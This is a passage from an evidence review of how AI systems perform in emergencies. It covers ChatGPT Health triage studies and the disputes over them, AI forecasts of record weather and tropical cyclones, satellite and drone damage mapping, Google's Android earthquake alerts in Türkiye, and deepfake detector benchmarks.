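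The researchers have the stronger argument, because the under-triage rate is a share of emergencies and doesn't fall just because emergencies are rare among users. The reviewer's point does matter for how many people the errors could harm. Another reviewer thought it unclear whether OpenAI had meant the product for true emergencies and asked the researchers to call their work a stress test, which they agreed to do. A stress test can't show how often the weaknesses it finds matter in ordinary use.

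The number of people at risk was also smaller than it seemed. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) puts daily use of ChatGPT Health at about 40 million people, but Advisory Board gives that figure for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health was still open to only a limited number of users, and that the company was working on safety before a wider release.

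OpenAI mainly replied that the test did not resemble normal use. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". OpenAI said people are supposed to answer follow-up questions and add context, rather than take a single answer as final.

The wording of the test supports part of this objection. The researchers instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question. They argued that it would probably do no better with real users, who often leave out symptoms, than with their tidy vignettes. That is a reasonable guess, but they had no data from real conversations to test it.

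### The same cases in other formats

A team at Macquarie University in Australia tested how much the format mattered. In the first version of its paper, the team gave five general-purpose models 17 of its own scenarios. The models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on natural messages than in the exam-like format. When they had to answer a question about an asthma patient with a letter, three of the models chose the emergency department in only 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts. When they could answer the same question in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. The team concluded that the format caused the failures, not the models' ability.

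After testing six models on the 60 original vignettes, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) dropped their claim that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. The latest version of their paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reports overall accuracy of 82% in the original format and 79% when the models gave free-text answers to messages in a patient's words. Accuracy rose to 84% in a third format, which used the patient's words but required the models to answer with a letter.

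The differences were much larger for the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how often the models sent each patient to the emergency department. Two of the six models also served as judges, converting all the free-text answers into letters. The table gives both counts where the judges disagreed.

| Vignette | Original format | Patient's words, free text | Patient's words, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|
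| Ketoacidosis with findings | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with findings | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Overall under-triage | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The 50% figure comes largely from a gap in the scale. The most urgent level is "emergency department now" and the next is "within 24–48 hours", with no level for "today". For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or a check was impossible. The judging models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions, so they often rated this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Every free-text answer that counted as a miss had that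 rating.

A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this kind of advice appropriate and safe, and disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. This is one doctor's opinion against that of three, but it matters a great deal because asthma produced most of the errors. That need is especially doubtful in the symptoms-only version, where the researchers removed the worrying carbon dioxide reading but kept the same correct answer.

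Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge limits to what their experiment can prove. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the advice itself may have changed along with its score. More importantly, the team did not retest ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia.

The test format can't by itself explain why ChatGPT Health did worse than the general models on the asthma case with findings, which weakens one defence of the product. In the original format, the six general models sent this patient to the emergency department every time, whereas ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 13 of 16 responses. Part of the reason may be that ChatGPT Health was running on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. The instructions that OpenAI adds to the product may also contribute.

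The comparison is imperfect because Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man, no friend makes a remark, and he faces no obstacle to care. They point out that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in that variant (25%). That rate makes the product look better than it is, because in the symptoms-only asthma case, this variant was the only one of the 16 that ChatGPT Health answered correctly.

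### Follow-up questions and real users

OpenAI's defence relies on conversation, so it matters whether chatbots ask for information they need. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on a held-out part of its 500 cases, in which a patient reveals information in up to three stages. It instructed the models to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of their answers. More often, they recommended some form of care too early.

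This makes it less likely that follow-up questions would have corrected the errors in the ChatGPT Health study, though Hua and colleagues tested general and medical models, not ChatGPT Health. The instruction to be brief may also have discouraged the models from asking questions. Their benchmark puts same-day advice in the same category as emergency care. This avoids the problem with same-day advice, but it also means the benchmark can't show how often a model recognises an emergency.

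How well an AI tool works in a real conversation also depends on what the user types. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial led by Oxford researchers. They gave 1,298 people invented medical scenarios and asked them to identify a possible condition and choose the right kind of care. Some participants used one of three AI models, and a control group used any source they liked.

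Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. On the choice of care, which corresponds to triage, the models averaged 56.3% alone and people using them scored below 44.2%. These people did no better than the control group on either measure. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received correct advice to seek emergency care.

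The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are several generations old. Current models would probably do better alone, and might be better at getting the facts from users. The gap between the two sets of scores is more likely to last, because it partly reflects how people behave. Users leave out symptoms and sometimes ignore or misunderstand correct advice. Testing a model on complete vignettes doesn't measure these problems.

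### Psychiatric emergencies and newer models

Not every chatbot does worst at the extremes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 of which were emergencies. Of the 415 usable responses to the emergencies, 23 (5.5%) under-triaged the case, all by recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%. When the researchers used clinicians' ratings to decide which vignettes were emergencies, they counted 35 misses in 430 responses (8.1%).

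These results are almost the reverse of those for ChatGPT Health. The chatbots correctly triaged 94% of the emergencies but only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Their average accuracy in this test was 53%, which understated how well they handled emergencies. They did well on emergencies partly because they were cautious with all patients. Of their 786 errors, 763 were recommendations for care that was too urgent, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to make more of these errors.

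When the chatbots did miss an emergency, they often recognised that the person was deteriorating but gave too much weight to the absence of an obvious warning sign, such as an active intention to die. These errors resemble the asthma errors. However, each chatbot received every relevant fact in one message, typically of more than 500 words, which few people in a crisis would write. Microsoft, which has an interest in the subject, employs two of the study's authors and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

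Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a test of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for medical questions, on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, all in the symptoms-only versions. This is more evidence that the 52% figure does not hold for AI triage in general.

Newer general models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the questions and scoring differed, but they suggest that it is still sensible to test for failures on breathing problems and that the choice of model matters.

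### Hospital tools and real patients

Hospital triage software has an easier task in one respect, because it usually has measurements and a nurse's notes. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology. Four tested models that predict which adults in an emergency department will deteriorate or need critical care, and these models had a combined AUC of 0.874.

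That is a good result for ranking patients, but Ashour and colleagues found little external validation and incomplete reporting of how the models perform at particular thresholds. They estimate that AI could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits while adding 45 to 120 false alarms. These numbers come from a model with assumed thresholds and rates of illness, and nobody has observed them in a hospital.

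AI can do better than nurses in direct comparisons, as *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* shows. ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians on 76.1% of patients, nurses on 53.1% and Grok 3 on 47.0%. Nurses are the right comparator for a hospital tool, and their result shows that human triage is far from perfect. But these percentages cover patients at every level of urgency, so a high score doesn't establish that a tool finds the sickest children.

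There is much less evidence on tools that patients use themselves before seeing anyone. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies with real patients published up to November 2025. They found four, all testing programs that follow fixed rules. No study of machine learning or generative AI met their criteria.

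Even the four studies contain few emergencies. One tool recognised all 10 emergencies in its study. Another missed 2 of the 16 patients who went to an emergency department within two days. A Finnish tool had a "safe triage" rate of 97.6%, but its sensitivity for urgent cases was only 62.6%. It under-triaged 151 of 877 patients, and the researchers classed most of those errors as safe. They also reviewed 21 critical assessments individually and found no harm to patient safety. This finding doesn't show how the tool would perform with a larger number of true emergencies.

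On this evidence, AI triage tools generally recognise emergencies with obvious signs. The version of ChatGPT Health available in January 2026 did poorly on the asthma patient whose findings were getting worse, and the format does not explain this, because other models passed the same test in that format. The evidence does not support the claim that it misses half of all emergencies. That figure reflects the choice of two patients, a disputed answer for one of them and a scale with no level for same-day care. None of these studies measured how often the current product misses emergencies in real conversations.

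## Do AI systems work in the disasters they are promoted for?

Weather forecasts are easier to check than medical advice because, within days, instruments around the world have recorded the actual weather. AI's results are mixed. Several AI models that beat the leading physics-based model on average did worse than it on record heat, cold and wind. But in 2025, a Google DeepMind model built for tropical cyclones predicted their paths better than the official American forecasts at most lead times, and their strength nearly as well as those forecasts did.

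### Record heat, cold and wind

A physics-based weather model calculates how the atmosphere will change using equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Instead of using these equations, most AI weather models learn how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another by training on ERA5, a reconstruction of decades of past weather. They need far less computing to produce a forecast. When Google DeepMind announced its GraphCast model in 2023, it promised "earlier warnings of extreme weather events" and mentioned cyclones and extreme temperatures.

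*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and two other AI models, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, from a Shanghai team, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The study counted a record whenever a land grid cell outside Antarctica was hotter, colder or windier in 2018 or 2020 than it had been in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

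Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most ranges, though Pangu-Weather did not. All three predicted wind better than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all ranges. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days and shrank beyond five days.

The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were mostly too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but by much less.

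The record counts overstate the size of the test. A single heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, twice a day for a week. Because the limits are set for each calendar month, an unusually mild January night also counts as a heat record although it endangers nobody, so many of the records were not disasters. The AI models probably still do poorly in disasters, since they did worst where records were broken by the largest margin.

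Another possible objection is that Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's own analysis of current conditions. This is standard practice in the field, and HRES still did better when they scored it and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same analysis. They did not compare any of the forecasts directly with weather station readings.

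### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell can reward bad forecasting. If a town's temperature reaches a record 42°C on one day of a 92-day summer, a forecaster who predicts 42°C every morning gets that day exactly right, while a careful colleague who predicted 39°C is three degrees out. A test restricted to record days would favour the first forecaster, whose predictions are useless on the other 91 days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Judging a triage tool by its sensitivity alone is the same mistake, because a tool can reach 100% sensitivity by calling everyone an emergency.

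HRES could in principle have scored better on records by constantly predicting extremes, so Zhang and colleagues checked for this. They reported errors over all weather, which were of similar size for all the models. This would not be the case if one of them constantly predicted extremes. They also counted false alarms and found that, at any given sensitivity to records, HRES had higher precision than the AI models. In a further check, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, using only occasions when both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate. This last check would be weak on its own because it leaves out every record that either model failed to predict, but together the checks make it very unlikely that the result is an artefact of selecting cases by outcome.

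### What the record test left out

All three AI models are deterministic, meaning that each produces a single forecast. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, calls them an "older generation" in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Newer AI models are probabilistic, meaning that they produce an ensemble, a set of many possible forecasts.

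Developers usually train deterministic models to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting an average. If a storm has an equal chance of reaching 60 or 120 knots, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 90 knots, a speed that will not occur. An ensemble of forecasts can include both possible speeds.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless expect probabilistic models to struggle with records, because they are trained on the same historical data. Sebastian Engelke, who co-wrote the study, told Tandon that such models are more likely to capture record-breaking extremes. Both could be right, since a few forecasts in an ensemble might reach a record while most fall short. The study did not test any of these newer models on record heat or cold.

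They also left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall figures are unreliable. They cite one case that suggests a model can sometimes predict unprecedented weather. GraphCast forecast the extraordinary rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred in other regions.

### A model built for cyclones

Google DeepMind designed WeatherNext Cyclones specifically for tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. According to the company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), it trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the observed positions and strengths of nearly 5,000 storms. The model therefore predicts a storm's maximum wind directly. With an ordinary AI weather model, a forecaster has to read the wind from a map whose grid squares may be 28 kilometres wide, which is too coarse to show the small core where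 the wind is strongest.

Google DeepMind says that on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as other models' two-day forecasts. A more demanding test came in 2025, when the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) used AI models in live forecasting for the first time. After each season, the NHC compares every forecast with its final account of where each storm went and how strong it was. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors for 2025. The table shows errors in a storm's path in nautical miles (1.85 km each) and in its maximum wind in knots.

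| Forecast | NHC official | DeepMind | US hurricane model (HFAI) | European physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic path, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 107.1 | 102.7 |
| Atlantic path, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 180.2 | 174.5 |
| Eastern Pacific path, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 85.4 | 71.0 |
| Eastern Pacific path, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 163.1 | 136.1 |
| Atlantic wind, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 29.6 |
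| Atlantic wind, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 35.3 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 3 days | 10.5 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 20.3 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 5 days | 14.2 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 26.0 |

DeepMind's model was clearly the best individual model for forecasting a storm's path. In forecasting strength, it matched the NHC's forecasters in the Atlantic at three days but fell behind them in the eastern Pacific, where the American hurricane model also beat it at five days. Strength was hard to forecast in the Atlantic that season, which produced three hurricanes of Category 5, the highest category. At ranges from 60 hours to five days, the NHC's own strength errors were at least 40% above their five-year average.

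The official forecast is unusually hard to match, because the forecasters could consult DeepMind's model and all the others before deciding. A model that equals it has done well. But the samples are small. The three-day Atlantic figures rest on about 100 forecasts, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm, and the comparison omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because DeepMind's model was not yet available. Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote Google DeepMind's scientific paper on the model, but the scoring is simple arithmetic on archived forecasts, which leaves little room for bias.

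An average over all storms could still hide how well a model forecasts the most dangerous ones, which strengthen abruptly just before they reach land. Forecasters call it rapid intensification when the maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots in a day. It accounted for about 10% of the NHC's Atlantic forecasts in 2025. The report compares models on these cases over three seasons combined, but DeepMind's model was available for only part of the last one. Some independent evidence comes from an anonymous referee of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), Google DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, who had tested the model's live forecasts and found them better than those of existing models for both strength and rapid intensification.

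The same referee criticised the paper's main comparison because it scored only occasions when every model had predicted the storm. This favours a system that misses many storms but forecasts the rest well. The referee also asked for each system's hit rate.

Google makes a stronger claim about Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm. Google says in *Ask a Scientist* that its predictions helped the NHC warn of the storm's rapid intensification, and that the extra day allowed "life-saving emergency preparations". The NHC's errors in forecasting Melissa's path were low. But one storm isn't enough to show how reliably the model predicts rapid intensification, and the number of lives saved depends on what people did with the warning.

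### Results in 2026

The pattern has continued. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's five-day path errors were as much as 30% smaller than the NHC's, while its strength errors were about the same. HCCA, which combines several models and corrects for their recent biases, produced the best strength forecasts. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled the figures, and he too is an author of the *Nature* paper.

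In October, Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm, much farther east than conventional models had first predicted. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's model came closest on location and predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days in advance, while the European and American physics ensembles were at least 24 hours late. But Michael Brennan, director of the National Hurricane Center, told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that the model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the center's blended forecast.

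Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one update to the next. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest path errors, but its predictions jumped around while the NHC's moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An official deciding whether to order an evacuation may reasonably prefer a forecast that doesn't reverse itself every six hours, even if its average error is slightly larger.

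### An agency that announced its model's weakness

In December 2025, NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS), a version of GraphCast that it had trained on additional data. The head of NOAA promised "improved accuracy for large-scale weather and tropical tracks". The announcement, in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, also said that the first version "shows a degradation in tropical cyclone intensity forecasts" and that later versions would address this.

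*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) had described the same trade-off two months earlier. AIGFS predicted cyclone paths five to six days ahead significantly better than NOAA's physics model, the GFS, while using about 0.3% of the computing, but its forecasts of storm strength were "somewhat degraded". When NOAA combined an AI ensemble with its physics ensemble, path forecasts improved appreciably, but strength forecasts were still worse than those of the physics ensemble alone. NOAA disclosed this weakness, which affects some of the most important target cases, on the day it launched the product.

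NOAA released an update in July 2026. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligance Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) says three changes to the training together improve forecasts of storm strength and reduce blurring, but gives no figures. A NOAA change log says strength forecasts are now "comparable to the GFS forecast". The log attributes this to version 1.0, which contradicts the launch announcement. The claim is probably about the July update, because the log mentions a new scoring method that resembles one the National Weather Service lists as new in July.

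Even if the claim is right, matching the GFS takes little skill. In the NHC's 2025 results for the Atlantic, the GFS's two-day forecasts were off by an average of 20.2 knots, compared with 12.3 for DeepMind's model and 22.9 for a simple baseline that uses only past storm behaviour.

### Why path is easier than strength

Large air currents steer a cyclone, and a coarse grid represents them well, but the cyclone's strength depends on processes in a core that may be only a few grid squares across. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark of models on storms from 2023, found that AI models predicted paths skilfully but produced realistic strength only after their output was corrected or with training designed for the task.

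Probabilistic training alone does not seem to be enough to forecast a storm's strength well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the ensemble technique on which WeatherNext Cyclones is based, in a general weather model. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, FGN assigned more probability to the storm's true location than ECMWF's physics ensemble did. But it underestimated maximum winds at short and medium ranges, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. This suggests that WeatherNext Cyclones owes its advantage on strength more to the storm archive than to the ensemble technique. The evidence is indirect, because the study took maximum winds from weather maps and did not test the cyclone model's direct predictions of strength.

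Part of the problem is that ERA5, the standard training dataset, underestimates the maximum winds of cyclones, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still predict storms that are too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and another AI model kept some of this bias even after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, which show stronger winds.

The method of further training matters too. Developers often train a model on chains of its own forecasts, a method they call rollout. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a model trained this way predicted cyclones' paths well but greatly underestimated their strength. Without rollout, most of the improvement in path forecasts remained and the bias in strength was much smaller. Rollout can't be the whole explanation, however, because NOAA's July update, which used a different scoring method,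 extended rollout to 72 hours and reportedly improved strength forecasts.

An easier remedy is to correct the forecast afterwards. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes such a correction for ECMWF's AI model. According to Local 10, it cut the model's error in storm strength to about a third when ECMWF applied it to past forecasts from 2025. If so simple a correction works that well, the uncorrected forecasts must already have contained much of the relevant information, but on the wrong scale. ECMWF has so far developed the correction only for single forecasts, not for the ensembles that hurricane forecasters prefer.

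Google DeepMind says it does not fully understand why its model predicts cyclone strength so accurately from such coarse data. But the company has shown that at least one AI model can forecast dangerous storms. This does not contradict the findings on record heat and cold. The cyclone model could learn from thousands of earlier storms, many of them severe, whereas a record temperature is by definition more extreme than anything in the training data for the same place and month.

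### Mapping damaged buildings

After a disaster, emergency managers need to know which buildings have collapsed. Developers promote AI as a way to find out within hours from satellite or drone images. Much of the research uses xBD, a dataset that Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues presented in *xBD: A Dataset for Assessing Building Damage from Satellite Imagery* (2019). It contains satellite images taken before and after 19 disasters, with the outlines of 850,736 buildings. Annotators used the images to grade buildings as undamaged, slightly damaged, badly damaged or destroyed.

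Undamaged buildings are by far the largest group, so a model could score high accuracy by finding no damage anywhere. xView2, a competition based on xBD, prevented this by using a harmonic mean across the four grades, which is close to zero if a model fails on any one of them. But its test images came from the same disasters as its training images, so a model could learn the roofs, light and debris of one hurricane from some streets and then assess the neighbouring streets. In a real emergency, it has to assess a disaster that was not in its training data.

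In *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection* (2020), Benson and Ecker tested how well models work in new disasters by keeping whole disasters out of the training data. Two competitive models did substantially worse on the new disasters. A model's score on familiar disasters also did not predict its score on new ones, so buyers could not use the leaderboard to tell which model would work best in the next disaster.

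One way around this problem is to train a model on images of the new disaster. After a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, a Microsoft team working with the American Red Cross labelled examples in new satellite images and trained a model on them. The process took less than two hours per image. Robinson and colleagues report in *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (2023) that, compared with data collected on the ground, the model had a precision of 86% and a sensitivity of 80% for damaged buildings. It missed one damaged building in five, so it is accurate enough to direct a first search but not to decide who receives aid. The test covered only one town and one kind of disaster.

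Drones take much more detailed pictures than satellites. Thomas Manzini, Priyankari Perali and Robin Murphy, who work on disaster robotics at Texas A&M University, trained a damage model on drone images with 21,716 building labels. Their paper, *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025), describes using the model during Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. That speed is useful when drone teams may bring back hundreds of gigabytes of images a day, but it doesn't measure how many of the 415 assessments were right.

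Several difficulties in the field had little to do with recognising damage, and a benchmark of carefully prepared images leaves most of them out. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System* (Manzini et al., 2025) lists images at varying resolutions, building outlines that did not line up with the images, poor wireless connections and file formats that responders could not readily use. These problems prevented, degraded or delayed the delivery of results.

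The team's *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini and colleagues, 2025) also tested the ground truth, comparing damage labels from satellite and drone images of the same 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes. The labels disagreed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20% relative to the drone labels. A model could therefore miss substantial damage and still score perfectly against the satellite labels. Drone labels can also be wrong, because a house can look intact from above after floodwater has ruined its interior.

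### The earthquake alerts in Türkiye

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts use the motion sensors in ordinary phones. When many stationary phones in one area start to shake, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude and warn people the strongest waves have not yet reached. The more urgent of its two alerts, "Take Action", fills the screen and sounds loudly even on a silenced phone. "Be Aware", which is for light shaking, is much less prominent. Google brought the service to Türkiye in 2021, promising a warning some seconds before the shaking. Not everyone would call the software AI, but Google promoted it for dangerous earthquakes, and nearly all of Google's experience with it came from smaller ones.

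On 6 February 2023, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck southern Türkiye at 4:17 in the morning. Another, almost as large, followed about nine hours later. More than 55,000 people died in Türkiye and Syria. Later that year, BBC reporters spoke to hundreds of people in the affected cities and found nobody who had received a warning before the first earthquake. Google insisted at the time that its earthquake alert system had sent alerts.

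It had, but very few of them were the urgent kind. Allen, Barski and colleagues, a team that included Google's own researchers, examined the failure in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (2025). They also replayed the first earthquake with revised software. The BBC reported these figures in July 2025:

| | Take Action | Be Aware |
|---|---|---|
| First earthquake, alerts sent | 469 | about 500,000 |
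| First earthquake, replayed with revised software | about 10 million | about 67 million |
| Second earthquake, alerts sent | 8,158 | almost 4 million |

During the first earthquake, the system estimated a magnitude between 4.5 and 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the real earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much energy as the highest estimate implied. Large earthquakes are especially likely to be underestimated because a long fault keeps breaking for tens of seconds, and the first waves to reach the phones can resemble those of a much smaller earthquake. Waiting for more data improves the estimate, but the people nearest the fault then lose their warning.

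The system's general record would not have revealed the weakness. Over three years, it detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month, and 85% of the people who received an alert and gave feedback said they had felt shaking. Very large earthquakes are too rare to affect such averages much. The feedback also left out the millions of people in Türkiye who should have received an alert but did not.

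Google revised its detection algorithms, and the replay suggests that the change was a large improvement. But the team made the revision after studying this earthquake, so the 10 million alerts show only that the revised software can handle the earthquake that exposed the flaw in the earlier version. Its performance in the next earthquake of that size is still unknown.

Google says the service is meant to supplement national warning systems. Where no national system exists, a missed alert leaves people no worse off than they would be without the service, unless their government put off building its own system because it was relying on Google's.

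## Can tools for checking war imagery handle images from wars?

People who check images from wars, unlike weather forecasters, have to allow for deliberate deception. A journalist or human rights investigator might receive an air strike clip that has passed through several messaging apps and includes speech in a language few software developers have studied. They need to know whether the clip is authentic, and where and when it was filmed.

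Detectors of AI-made media can answer only some of the questions about a war image. Tuquero (2026) reports in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* that much of the viral imagery during the Iran war of 2026 was either AI-generated or old footage presented as new. A perfect detector would correctly pass the old footage as real but miss the false caption. General chatbots can at least attempt all the questions, and many people now use them to check war imagery.

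Both kinds of tool often fail on difficult images. The best commercial detectors are considerably better than the free ones, but there is very little evidence on how well they handle war images.

### How detectors recognise generated media

Most detectors are models trained on real photographs and the output of known generators to tell the two apart. Generators leave slight regularities in texture, or in the balance of coarse and fine detail, that the model can use even when a person wouldn't notice them.

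These traces are fragile. Social media platforms compress images by discarding fine detail that viewers are unlikely to notice, including many of the traces. When someone photographs a screen, the camera records new pixels with its own noise and colours. A new generator may leave traces that the detector was not built to find. Any of these changes can let a fake pass as real. Compression can also make a detector flag a real photograph as fake, if the damage resembles a generator's trace.

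### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had questioned. The items came from posts on X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated, and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and later to the public. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. It covers 52 languages, though nearly 79% is in English.

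Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source detectors for each type of media and 22 commercial models from companies that had partnered with TrueMedia.org. The table shows the open-source detectors' average AUC on the older tests their developers had used and on the new collection. It also shows the best commercial model's results.

| | Open-source, older tests | Open-source, new collection | Best commercial AUC | Best commercial accuracy |
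|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their results for the individual video detectors give an average fall of about 41%. A detector that falls this far from a nearly perfect score can barely detect fakes.

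The commercial models did much better. The best one for images had a sensitivity of 71% and a precision of 99%, so it missed 29% of the fakes, and only about 1% of the images it flagged were real. The audio result is less reliable because when the labellers could not trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed, which favours commercial detectors.

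Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained people would reach at least 90% accuracy, which no commercial model did. They inferred this from a recheck of about a tenth of the labels, in which the team's leader disagreed with 6.6% to 9% of them. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, since two people can agree on a wrong label. The labellers could also search for the original source of an image, while the detectors had only the file.

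The collection also leaves out some of the images that matter most in a war. The labellers excluded anything they could not classify as real or fake, so the hardest cases are missing. They also removed images and videos without realistic faces, because most detectors of this kind look for altered people. That rule would exclude a photograph of a bombed street with nobody in it.

Some of the detectors' weaknesses would probably matter in war footage. Video detectors were 17% less accurate when someone had altered an object, place or body instead of a face. Even after further training on part of the collection, the detectors did worse on images with text across them, on speech in languages other than English and on recordings with background noise.

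### Better tuning and fixed thresholds

The open-source detectors did poorly partly because of how they were trained. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) more carefully tuned a simple method that had reached 63% accuracy on the images, adjusting settings such as how fast the model learned. Its accuracy rose to 81%, one point below the best commercial model. Labelling every image "fake" would have scored 61%, because 61% of the images were fake.

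That is a large improvement for a free method, and it weakens the claim that detection fails on real social media images. However, the model was trained on 60% of the same collection and tested on the rest, so it had already learned from fakes of the same year and from the same sources. No detector has that advantage when a new generator appears during a war.

A newer system, described in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), reached an AUC of 0.915 and an accuracy of 85.8% on the images, about level with the best commercial model. But the images were two years old by then, so developers had had time to study the generators of 2024, whereas a forger can use the latest one. Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS try to reduce this delay by continually adding samples from new generators to a set of more than 50,000 items, described in *Introducing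 the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025).

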